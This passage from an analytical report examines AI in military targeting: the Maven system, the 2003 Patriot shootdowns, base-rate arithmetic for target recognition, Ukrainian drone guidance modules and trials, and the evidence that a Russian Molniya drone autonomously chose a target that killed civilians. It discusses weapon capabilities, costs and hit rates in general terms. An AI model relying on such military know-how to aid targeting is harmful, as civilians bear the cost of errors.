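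These figures are more than two years old and may be much too low for the current software. NGA took over much of Maven in 2023. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), NGA's head, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent and that the number of military users had quadrupled in a year. He partly credited work on the models' accuracy but gave no new accuracy figure. He also said that analysts always look for corroboration before they call an identification positive.

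Corroborating the targets Maven identifies may be getting harder. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterward, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the error rate stays the same, five times as many targets will include five times as many errors, and people will have less time to catch each one.

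### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defense system used in the Iraq war, classified objects by criteria that people had programmed into it. Its crews had about a minute to check the identification and decide whether to fire. In two accidents in March and April 2003, they shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and also checked whether an object answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to fit many models from around the world,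 and the Tornado's descent met them. Its transponder did not answer the signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The target was an aircraft, and their missile killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it criticized the rules. It concluded that the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United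 States, so the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder's failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. A working transponder would have prevented the attack, but transponders sometimes fail, and the criteria were so broad that a single electrical fault was enough to make a friendly aircraft a target.

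On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. According to the official summary, the reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile," and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

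The summary does not cover how the operators mistook a plane for a missile. But three groups could have caught the error, and their agreement made it worse. Similar radars with similar criteria can easily misidentify the same aircraft in the same way, so a second report may provide much less confirmation than it appears to.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that weapons built on machine learning need their own rules, partly because a model's performance can drop sharply outside the conditions it was trained in. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They contrast these weapons with older, predictable ones like the Harpy. But the Patriot's programmed criteria failed in much the same way, when the system encountered an aircraft that its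 programmers had not allowed for. The British investigators could at least read the criteria and conclude that they were too broad. Investigators cannot read a neural network this way, so a similar fault could be much harder to find and fix.

### When real targets are rare

The missiles Patriot crews were looking for were also rare compared with aircraft. UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day, or over 20,000 flights in three weeks. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land. Not every flight came within a Patriot's range, but if the system had mistaken one in a thousand of all these flights for a missile, it would have produced about 20 false alarms, more than the 15 real missiles.

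The same arithmetic applies on the ground. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an area with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles. It detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the civilian ones, far better than any of the field results above. On average it will flag 9.5 military vehicles and 9.9 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

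A short formula separates the effect of the place from the effect of the software:

correct ÷ wrong = (military ÷ civilian vehicles) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the example, the recognizer is 95 times as likely to flag a given military vehicle as a given civilian one. But there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so a flagged vehicle is about as likely to be civilian as military. In the next table, the software is the same and only the number of military vehicles changes.

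| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Military share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

Better detection hardly helps when targets are rare. If the recognizer found every military vehicle, the military share in the third row would rise only from 49 to 50 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 91 percent, as much as if real targets were ten times as common. A larger model therefore reduces the danger to bystanders only if it produces fewer false alarms where the weapon operates. A benchmark with no civilian traffic cannot measure that.

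### Low skill does not mean low harm

A weapon does no harm if its recognizer is so poor that it never reports a match, because the weapon then never attacks, but a recognizer that accepts weak matches will report many targets to attack. Hit rates, including those reported from Ukraine, measure how often weapons reached the objects they were steering toward, whether or not those objects were military targets.

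As recognition improves, a smaller share of attacks hits the wrong target, but total harm also depends on the number of attacks. The figures in the next table are invented. Each drone searches an area with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles and attacks the first one it identifies as military. The army sends more drones as they become more useful.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of attacks on civilian vehicles | Drones sent | Civilian vehicles attacked |
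|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 95% | 1% | 51% | 200 | 102 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9% | 2,000 | 189 |

The best recognizer does the most total harm to civilians, even though the worst is by far the most dangerous per drone. An army that sent 200 drones in every case would instead do the most harm with the worst recognizer, attacking 190 civilian vehicles compared with 19 using the best. An army that did not mind hitting civilians might well send thousands of drones with the worst recognizer. Better recognition can therefore raise or lower civilian harm, depending on how commanders use it.

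### Whether better recognition would spare civilians

Some people who worked on Maven believe that better recognition would save lives. Kraus describes a US drone strike, made without Maven, that killed 10 civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the project. Another, recalling a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

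The 2024 comparison contradicts that last claim, at least for tanks, since the soldiers did considerably better than the software. But during an early US raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A system that reliably spotted people near a target could give a commander a reason to hold fire.

Software might also catch errors that don't come from sensors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers a 2026 strike on a school that US investigators believed American forces had likely carried out, and reports that a military targeting database was out of date. Some targeting experts hope that automatic cross-checks against public services such as Google Maps would flag such sites for a person to review. This use of AI seems promising and doesn't require a weapon that chooses its own targets.

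So far this evidence consists of anecdotes and plausible mechanisms. To show that better recognition spares civilians, researchers would have to compare civilian deaths with and without it, including deaths from any extra strikes it made possible. Kraus considers it unclear whether automation would raise or lower civilian deaths overall, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. In the invented example, cutting the civilian share of attacks from 51 to 9 percent saves civilians only if the number of attacks grows less than about fivefold. Maven's daily capacity for processing targets grew fivefold, although processing a target falls well short of attacking it.

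Every company that makes drones for Ukraine and spoke with Military Times said it still leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. A representative of one, Aero Center, said this was meant to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, but they also know their recognizers' error rates better than outsiders do.

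## Ukraine's cheap guidance modules, 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones is used after an operator has picked the target. A guidance module, a small computer that often comes with its own camera, then steers the drone over roughly the last 100 to 1,000 meters. This terminal guidance does not by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon. But a module that already processes camera images and steers the drone needs only recognition software and a rule for choosing to select targets too, and some Ukrainian makers have been working on this.

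### What jamming does to a remotely piloted drone

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots watch live video and steer by radio. Jammers drown out the radio signal. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, interviewed dozens of officers, officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. They said Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 meters. Pilots therefore tend to lose control just before impact, when steering matters most.

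Onboard steering also helps with other problems pilots face. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. The video can lag by two to three seconds, so a moving truck is no longer where the pilot sees it.

With a module, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the video, then flips a switch. A square appears around the target, and the software tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. The pilot may be able to make small corrections while the link holds, and the drone keeps steering toward the target if the link drops.

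To track an object, the software only has to find the same patch of the picture in the next frame. It does not have to identify the object, so it can follow a bus as easily as a tank. Basic terminal guidance therefore requires even less capability than automatic target recognition (ATR), and it cannot correct the mistake if a pilot picks the wrong vehicle.

It also reduces human control, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack. At an assumed speed of 20 meters per second, a drone is beyond the pilot's control for 5 seconds if it locks on from 100 meters away, and for 50 seconds if it locks on from 1,000 meters. A longer range gets around more jamming, but it also leaves more time for the situation at the target to change, for example if an ambulance pulls up beside it.

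### Small models, public software and a $50 module

Ukrainian developers mostly train small models for particular jobs. Bondar traces part of this approach to Avengers, a group of volunteers that became a team within the defense ministry. In 2022 the team trained models to count and locate Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the traffic stopped and the models became much less useful. The team then had to work with drone video, in which vehicles appeared at other angles, sizes and resolutions, so it collected and labeled new data. The same kind of change in conditions sharply reduced accuracy in the radar experiments.

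The team found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for all footage. It also set aside test images, some showing tanks in different colors, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets. Companies can train their own models on selected parts of the ministry's data. Many start with public computer-vision models, which already recognize common shapes, and retrain them on combat footage or pictures from social media. The models have to run on a small, inexpensive chip aboard an expendable drone, so they are tiny by the standards of AI laws.

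Many of these "small datasets", however, are selections from a large shared collection, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* puts at 5 million labeled frames from the battlefield. A company that needs only pictures from a certain height and type of camera can use a small part of it, but people had to film and label the whole collection. An army that isn't fighting a war would find the collection much harder to copy than the hardware.

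The ministry also reports that its system detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video, in 2.2 seconds per item, but it gives no false-alarm rate. People review this footage on the ground, so a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but the same error in a weapon that chose its own targets could kill someone.

One maker told Bondar that its module, with a camera, a small computer and software, costs around $50 to $100. That is the company's own figure, and it excludes the drone, the warhead and the work of gathering training data. A module could be worth buying even at several times that price. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100. A pilot who hits 15 percent of the time without the module uses 6.7 drones per hit on average, at a cost of about $3,300. If the module raised the hit rate to 75 percent, the average would fall to 1.3 drones and $800. The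 module would pay for itself at a hit rate of 18 percent.

### How far to trust the hit rates

The 75 percent in that example is the midpoint of the higher range in Bondar's best-known finding, that terminal guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed that these figures were correct, but Bondar did not measure them, and CSIS published no counts of launches and hits.

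Such estimates may be unreliable. Drone makers benefit from high numbers, and people in a small industry may be repeating the same number to each other. It is also unclear whether the estimates cover every launch, including drones that crashed or were shot down on the way, or only drones that locked onto a target. Interviewees also counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, even if the drone missed the part of a tank it needed to strike to destroy it.

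The size of the improvement depends even more on the success rate without a module. Bondar says the modules make strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be at least sevenfold. But her interviewees also said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without a module. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses that range and reports a rise to around 80 percent, which is 1.6 to 2.7 times the starting rate.

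| Hit rate without a module | Hit rate with a module | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70–80% | 7 to 8 times |
| 20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 4 times |
| 30% | 80% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |

The modules probably help a great deal, but how much depends on the pilot. They seem to help novices most, which fits Bondar's report that soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day. The software now does part of what used to require a pilot's skill, but with basic terminal guidance the pilot still has to recognize the target, so a high hit rate is not evidence that the software recognizes targets well.

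### From half a percent of drones to a tenfold rise in hits

Few drones had this guidance in 2024. Late that year, *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems, but on only a small proportion of its fleet. Bondar found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds the country produced that year. She cautioned that the true total may be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). The figure also counts drones Ukraine had begun buying, not drones used in combat.

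Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." That looks far too high, because if half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the fleet hits 2.5 times as often. The rest of a twelvefold increase would have to come from buying many more drones.

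In mid-2025, Ukraine still seemed far from that goal. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reported that both sides were racing to develop AI drones but neither was yet using them at scale.

That assessment now looks dated for terminal guidance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use against Russian targets, and over 200 Ukrainian companies producing AI-enabled drones. It wants every front-line drone to have this technology. In September 2026 it announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without the January number, this shows rapid growth but not how common the guidance has become.

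### The trials of September 2026

The ministry announced this along with the results of a trial it ran with Brave1, the government's defense innovation cluster. According to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), the trial was the first large test of the technology with one scenario and fixed criteria for all makers. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot's help. Seven makers took part, and each had up to three tries to get two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

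These are better evidence than interviews, though three tries is a small sample. If a drone's true hit rate is p, its chance of at least two hits in three tries is 3p² − 2p³. The table assumes that all seven drones are equally good and that the tries are independent.

| True hit rate | Chance that a maker passes | Expected passes out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.5 |
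| 75% | 84% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 97% | 6.8 |

Six passes are about what one would expect if the drones hit 75 percent of the time, which agrees with Bondar's interviewees. A rate of 90 percent would fit nearly as well, but 15 percent can be ruled out. At 50 percent, the chance of six or more passes would be only about 6 percent. The hit rate at the front is probably lower than on the test range, because makers presumably sent their best equipment and pilots, and the published criteria cover one vehicle and do not include jamming, decoys, snow or civilian traffic.

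Pilots in the trial took their hands off the controls only after the drone had locked on, and the ministry said that a person decides whether to use the weapon, according to Шподарева (2026), *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*. The headline of this Ukrainian news story, which means "AI drones find and destroy targets themselves," is an example of coverage that made the trial sound like a test of autonomous weapons. The drone had to detect the vehicle as well as hit it, so software may have helped with the first two tasks. However, the drone didn't have to choose between targets, because there was only one on the range.

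### What was automated in Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers and other military aircraft deep inside Russia with FPV drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the SBU targeted five airbases and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The attack on the fifth failed because munitions exploded on the way. The SBU put the damage at more than $7 billion.

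The operation is often cited as a breakthrough for AI in war, partly because of Ukrainian statements. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports in its headline that, according to Ukraine, the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing the signal. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* similarly reports that drones that lost contact switched to preprogrammed flight paths and AI algorithms, and that their warheads activated automatically at the targets.

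Other accounts describe much less autonomy. According to CEPA, people programmed the routes in advance, and operators steered the drones at weak points marked by SBU planners. CEPA considers AI guidance in the final dive possible but finds "no direct evidence" for it. RBC-Ukraine also reports that the operators received specific targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the navigation to an old open-source autopilot used by hobbyists, which kept drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal. It also mentions reports that planners had trained AI on old Russian planes in museums to prepare the drones to hit weak spots.

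These accounts are mostly compatible. People found, identified and chose the targets before takeoff, an autopilot flew part of the route, and pilots carried out many of the final attacks. Software may have completed some attacks after the link failed, but that would still be terminal guidance. Parked bombers are large, distinctive and stationary, and the planners knew which bases they were on. As with older weapons, knowing the targets' location made up for most of what the drones could not do.

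### When "autonomous" means preprogrammed

Spiderweb supports the common view among specialists that "autonomous" is often a marketing word for a machine that follows prewritten instructions. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper that sets a strict standard for autonomy, criticizes "marketing noise." It says most drones fall out of the sky or drift off course without a continuous link to an operator.

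Loose terminology adds to the confusion. Bondar notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all of the machines by remote control, although some called the attack a seminal moment in warfare.

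The long-range Lyutyi drone has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It can fly parts of a planned route by itself, but an operator mostly flies the final approach by hand, working from a 15 to 20 page plan that covers the mission minute by minute. With an FPV drone that has a guidance module, a person flies most of the way and software flies the end. Neither drone chooses what to attack, though news reports may call both autonomous.

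The skeptics are right about most of these systems. But a preprogrammed weapon can still be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The Harpy was, even though it selected its targets by following instructions written in advance. So when someone calls a drone autonomous, the useful question is which of the four tasks it performs.

| System | Find | Identify | Choose | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
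| With basic terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| With terminal guidance and ATR | Software | Software | Pilot | Software |
| Lyutyi | Planners | Planners | Planners | Operator, after a partly automatic flight |
| Operation Spiderweb | Planners | Planners | Planners and operators | Operators, perhaps with software |
| September 2026 trials | Pilot, software or both | Pilot, software or both | Pilot | Software |
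| One-off test described by Aero Center | Software | Software | Software | Software |

### From terminal guidance to target selection

The last row of the table is the only case in which nobody chose the target. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, described the test in June 2026. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which draws on New Scientist and Ars Technica, the company's quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, meant to detect and attack any target in a set area. Pilots later sent other drones to check the results and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyi concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

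This evidence is weak. It rests on one executive whose company sells drones, and soldiers near a front line can die in many ways. The date is also uncertain. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, which would be mid-2024, but also during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which was in 2023. The account is still technically plausible, because drones that could attack anything in the area didn't need to distinguish a soldier from a farmer or one side's troops from the other's. Their users, though, would have had to know that only enemy soldiers were there.

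In March 2025, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. A single earlier test would not contradict that. Her own study shows how close some companies already were. One maker had a five-stage plan that began with terminal guidance. In the third stage, which was already being tested, neural networks would identify and track targets on very cheap hardware. The company hoped that a pilot would eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Another company's software could already recognize infantry, trucks, tanks, minivans and civilian cars from a kilometer away, which could help a pilot avoid civilian cars or help a drone attack them.

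Jamming gives armies a reason to let drones select their own targets. Terminal guidance works only if the pilot sees the target before the link fails. Russia's stronger jammers cover whole areas, where the link may fail before the pilot sees a target. A drone there has to find its own target or return without attacking, so each improvement in jamming makes autonomous target selection more attractive. The shortage of soldiers does too, because a pilot who has to approve each attack can handle only a limited number of drones.

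Reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that some units may already let drones choose targets alone, or be close to it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) recalls that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March that AI helped their drones pick out a specific target from a database, lock onto it and strike it, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone chooses a target alone, or only that it finishes an attack after the link drops. The headline of Мартищенко's *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report from the front, translates as "Found, struck. Now without an operator," but a speaker quoted under it describes a more modest system, an AI that detects a target from a kilometer away, when a person might not, and guides the drone with a little square on the screen. This is automatic target recognition with terminal guidance, and a person could still choose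 the target.

Ukraine's government maintains that an operator makes the final decision on what to attack. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI may take the lead in combat decisions by 2027, which implies he thinks it does not yet do so. Both could be true even if individual units or makers give AI more control.

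The September trials did not measure how well such drones would choose targets, because a drone only had to follow one vehicle to pass. A comparable trial of target selection would include civilian vehicles and friendly troops, and would count attacks on them as well as hits on the intended targets.

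## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

Two months before Ukraine's trials, Russia appears to have sent drones that chose their own targets into a city full of civilians. On the afternoon of July 6, 2026, one of them exploded by a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in southeastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. An early news story, prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, so the third victim probably died later.

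On August 24, The New York Times published an investigation of the attack, and most later accounts draw on it. Its sources were Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. They make a good case that this type of drone chooses what to hit, though the case is weaker for the particular drone that killed three people.

### What people set and what the drone chose

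The weapon was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces it to volunteers working in garages and puts its initial cost at about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, more than five times the number of Lancets, which are loitering munitions that cost around $50,000 each. The ordinary Molniya has only terminal guidance, so an operator picks the target.

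The version over Zaporizhzhia seems to have worked differently. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains that an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a gas station. On the way, the drone can compare the ground below with stored terrain images to stay on course. As it gets close, its software looks for types of objects it has learned to recognize and steers toward one. On July 6 that object was probably a propane tank.

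The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to maneuver around a building near the station and exploded there. Nobody has published a technical explanation. The software may have been able to recognize a tank and steer toward it but not to detect a wall in between, since avoiding obstacles is a separate capability.

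People had already decided to attack a gas station, and the software selected only which object there to hit. PBS's *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time*, an Associated Press story from the same month, reports that Russian forces were increasingly targeting gas stations. They hit five in the Dnipropetrovsk region in one night, killing a woman. Some coverage blurs the distinction between what people decided and what the software did. For example, Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone "determined targets on its own."

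Whether the drone fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target: the gas station, which people chose, or the propane tank, which the software chose as its aim point. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) treats the tank as the target, and adds that the operators may have designated an area instead of a specific target.

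The size of the search area affects how much of the choice of target is left to the drone. A drone that will dive at any fuel tank in a district selects which neighborhood to endanger, while one that searches only one gas station mostly carries out a person's decision. The published accounts don't establish how far from the station this drone would have searched.

### The evidence for autonomy

To show that the drone chose its target, investigators had to rule out the simpler explanations that a pilot steered it or that it flew to fixed coordinates. The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly each finding counts against each explanation.

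| Finding | Against a pilot | Against fixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Strong | None |
| No radio signals from the group | Strong | None |
| Onboard computer suited to AI | Weak | Weak |
| Terrain images in memory | Weak | None |
| Code for recognizing kinds of target | Weak | Strong |

Investigators found video cameras on the drones but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defense minister, described a recovered Molniya with only a camera and a computer. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that this setup had previously appeared only on the V2U, the Russian drone that Just Security uses as an example of an autonomous weapon.

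Beskrestnov also warned of the danger before the strike. On July 3, according to DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026), he wrote that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia on a mass scale. The timing makes the autonomy claim more credible, because it means Ukrainian officials did not invent it to explain the deaths.

The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This radio silence is the most direct published evidence about the fatal flight, but it doesn't completely exclude a pilot, who could have steered through a fiber-optic cable. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* reports Beskrestnov's warning that Russia is testing a fiber-optic Molniya. But such a drone trails a long cable, which investigators would probably have noticed.

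The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia makes for robotics and computer vision. It costs a few hundred dollars. In July, TechRadar noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside the recovered Molniya. The Times later showed its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that the module in them was a Jetson Orin. This is the main piece of evidence that someone outside Ukraine has checked.

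However, a person can also control a drone that carries the same computer. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a long-range attack drone, recovered in June 2025, that had both a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let operators steer it from up to 150 kilometers away.

The terrain images are also compatible with a drone that does not select its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates still has to navigate. American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by comparing the ground with stored images in the 1980s.

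The most important evidence is the module's software, which Ukrainian experts could read because the Russians had not encrypted it. They said it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, and Militarnyi reports that these included gas station infrastructure. A drone without an antenna cannot send what it recognizes to an operator, so there is little reason to install such software unless it helps steer the drone. The software therefore makes it unlikely that the drone was flying to fixed coordinates, and a pilot is unlikely because there was no antenna.

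### What remains uncertain

Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials let the Times reporters see two of these and photograph their Nvidia modules. But as Meduza points out, the article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone.

Later accounts disagree about where the evidence came from. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that officials pulled a computer from the debris of the fatal drone, while The Insider mentions modules in the wreckage of other drones. Drones from the same attack may have differed, although it is reasonable to assume they were alike. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and an army running tests might well launch several versions at once, including some that fly to fixed coordinates for comparison.

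Almost everything else, including the analysis of the code, also comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Ukraine's military intelligence service has an interest in publicizing discoveries of Western electronics because it uses them to argue for tighter sanctions. That is no reason to think the officials are lying, but an outside laboratory could check the code fairly easily if Ukraine gave it a copy.

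Gizmodo reported that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident. Nvidia responded that it does not sell the modules in Russia, did not design them for military use and cannot track them after a sale.

Many reports call the attack a first, which is true only with several qualifications. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, which can't be right if it includes landmines. Both claims also cover only Russian weapons. The Ukrainian test described by Aero Center and in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) may have killed people earlier.

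The V2U drone may also be an earlier case. CSIS considers it likely that Russia has fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon, with civilian casualties. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. But it also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, and that the versions without modems were intercepted in October and November. If the drones in May also had modems, an operator could have redirected them.

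### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier claim of this kind had much less evidence to support it. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel as saying that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2." The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition.

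According to the passage, users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition," which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* is typical of the headlines that followed.

The panel's wording supports less than that, because the "or" means some or all of the attacks could have come from remotely piloted aircraft. "Remotely engaged" also suggests that at least some of them had a distant operator. The sentence about connectivity describes what the weapons could do, and does not establish that any of them actually found and attacked a target alone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone.

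Supporters of the claim can cite the manufacturer, STM, which according to The Independent described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets. But that description shows at most that the weapon has such a mode. The dispute has lasted because the passage doesn't link any particular attack or victim to a Kargu-2 that was selecting targets autonomously.

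| | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | V2U, May 2025 | Kargu-2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the weapon select targets? | Yes, according to experts who read code from a recovered module | Reportedly | Yes, according to its maker |
| Could an operator step in? | Apparently not | Possibly, through a modem | Unclear |
| Did it select in this attack? | Probably | Inferred from its flight | Not shown |
| Known victims | Three dead | Unclear for this attack | None confirmed |

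### How to prove that a machine chose

A weapon's capabilities are easier to establish than its behavior in a particular attack. To show that a machine chose a target, an investigator needs to know that no person could have directed the weapon at the time, that its software could select a target, and that this software was in control in the last seconds of flight. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is good on the first two points but largely indirect on the third.

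The best evidence of whether the drone chose its target would be a record from the drone, such as a mission file with the area its operators had set, or a log of the objects it detected and the one it steered toward. If the mission file contained the exact position of a propane tank, the drone may not have chosen the target itself. Without such records, investigators could run the recovered software on video of a gas station and then move or remove the tanks in the picture. If the software then steered somewhere else, that would suggest it selects targets rather than following coordinates.

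A drone that carries out its attack usually destroys its computer and the evidence on it. Investigators learn mostly from drones that crash or fail to explode, and have to assume that the others were the same. If Russia encrypts future modules, even an intact drone might reveal only its hardware.

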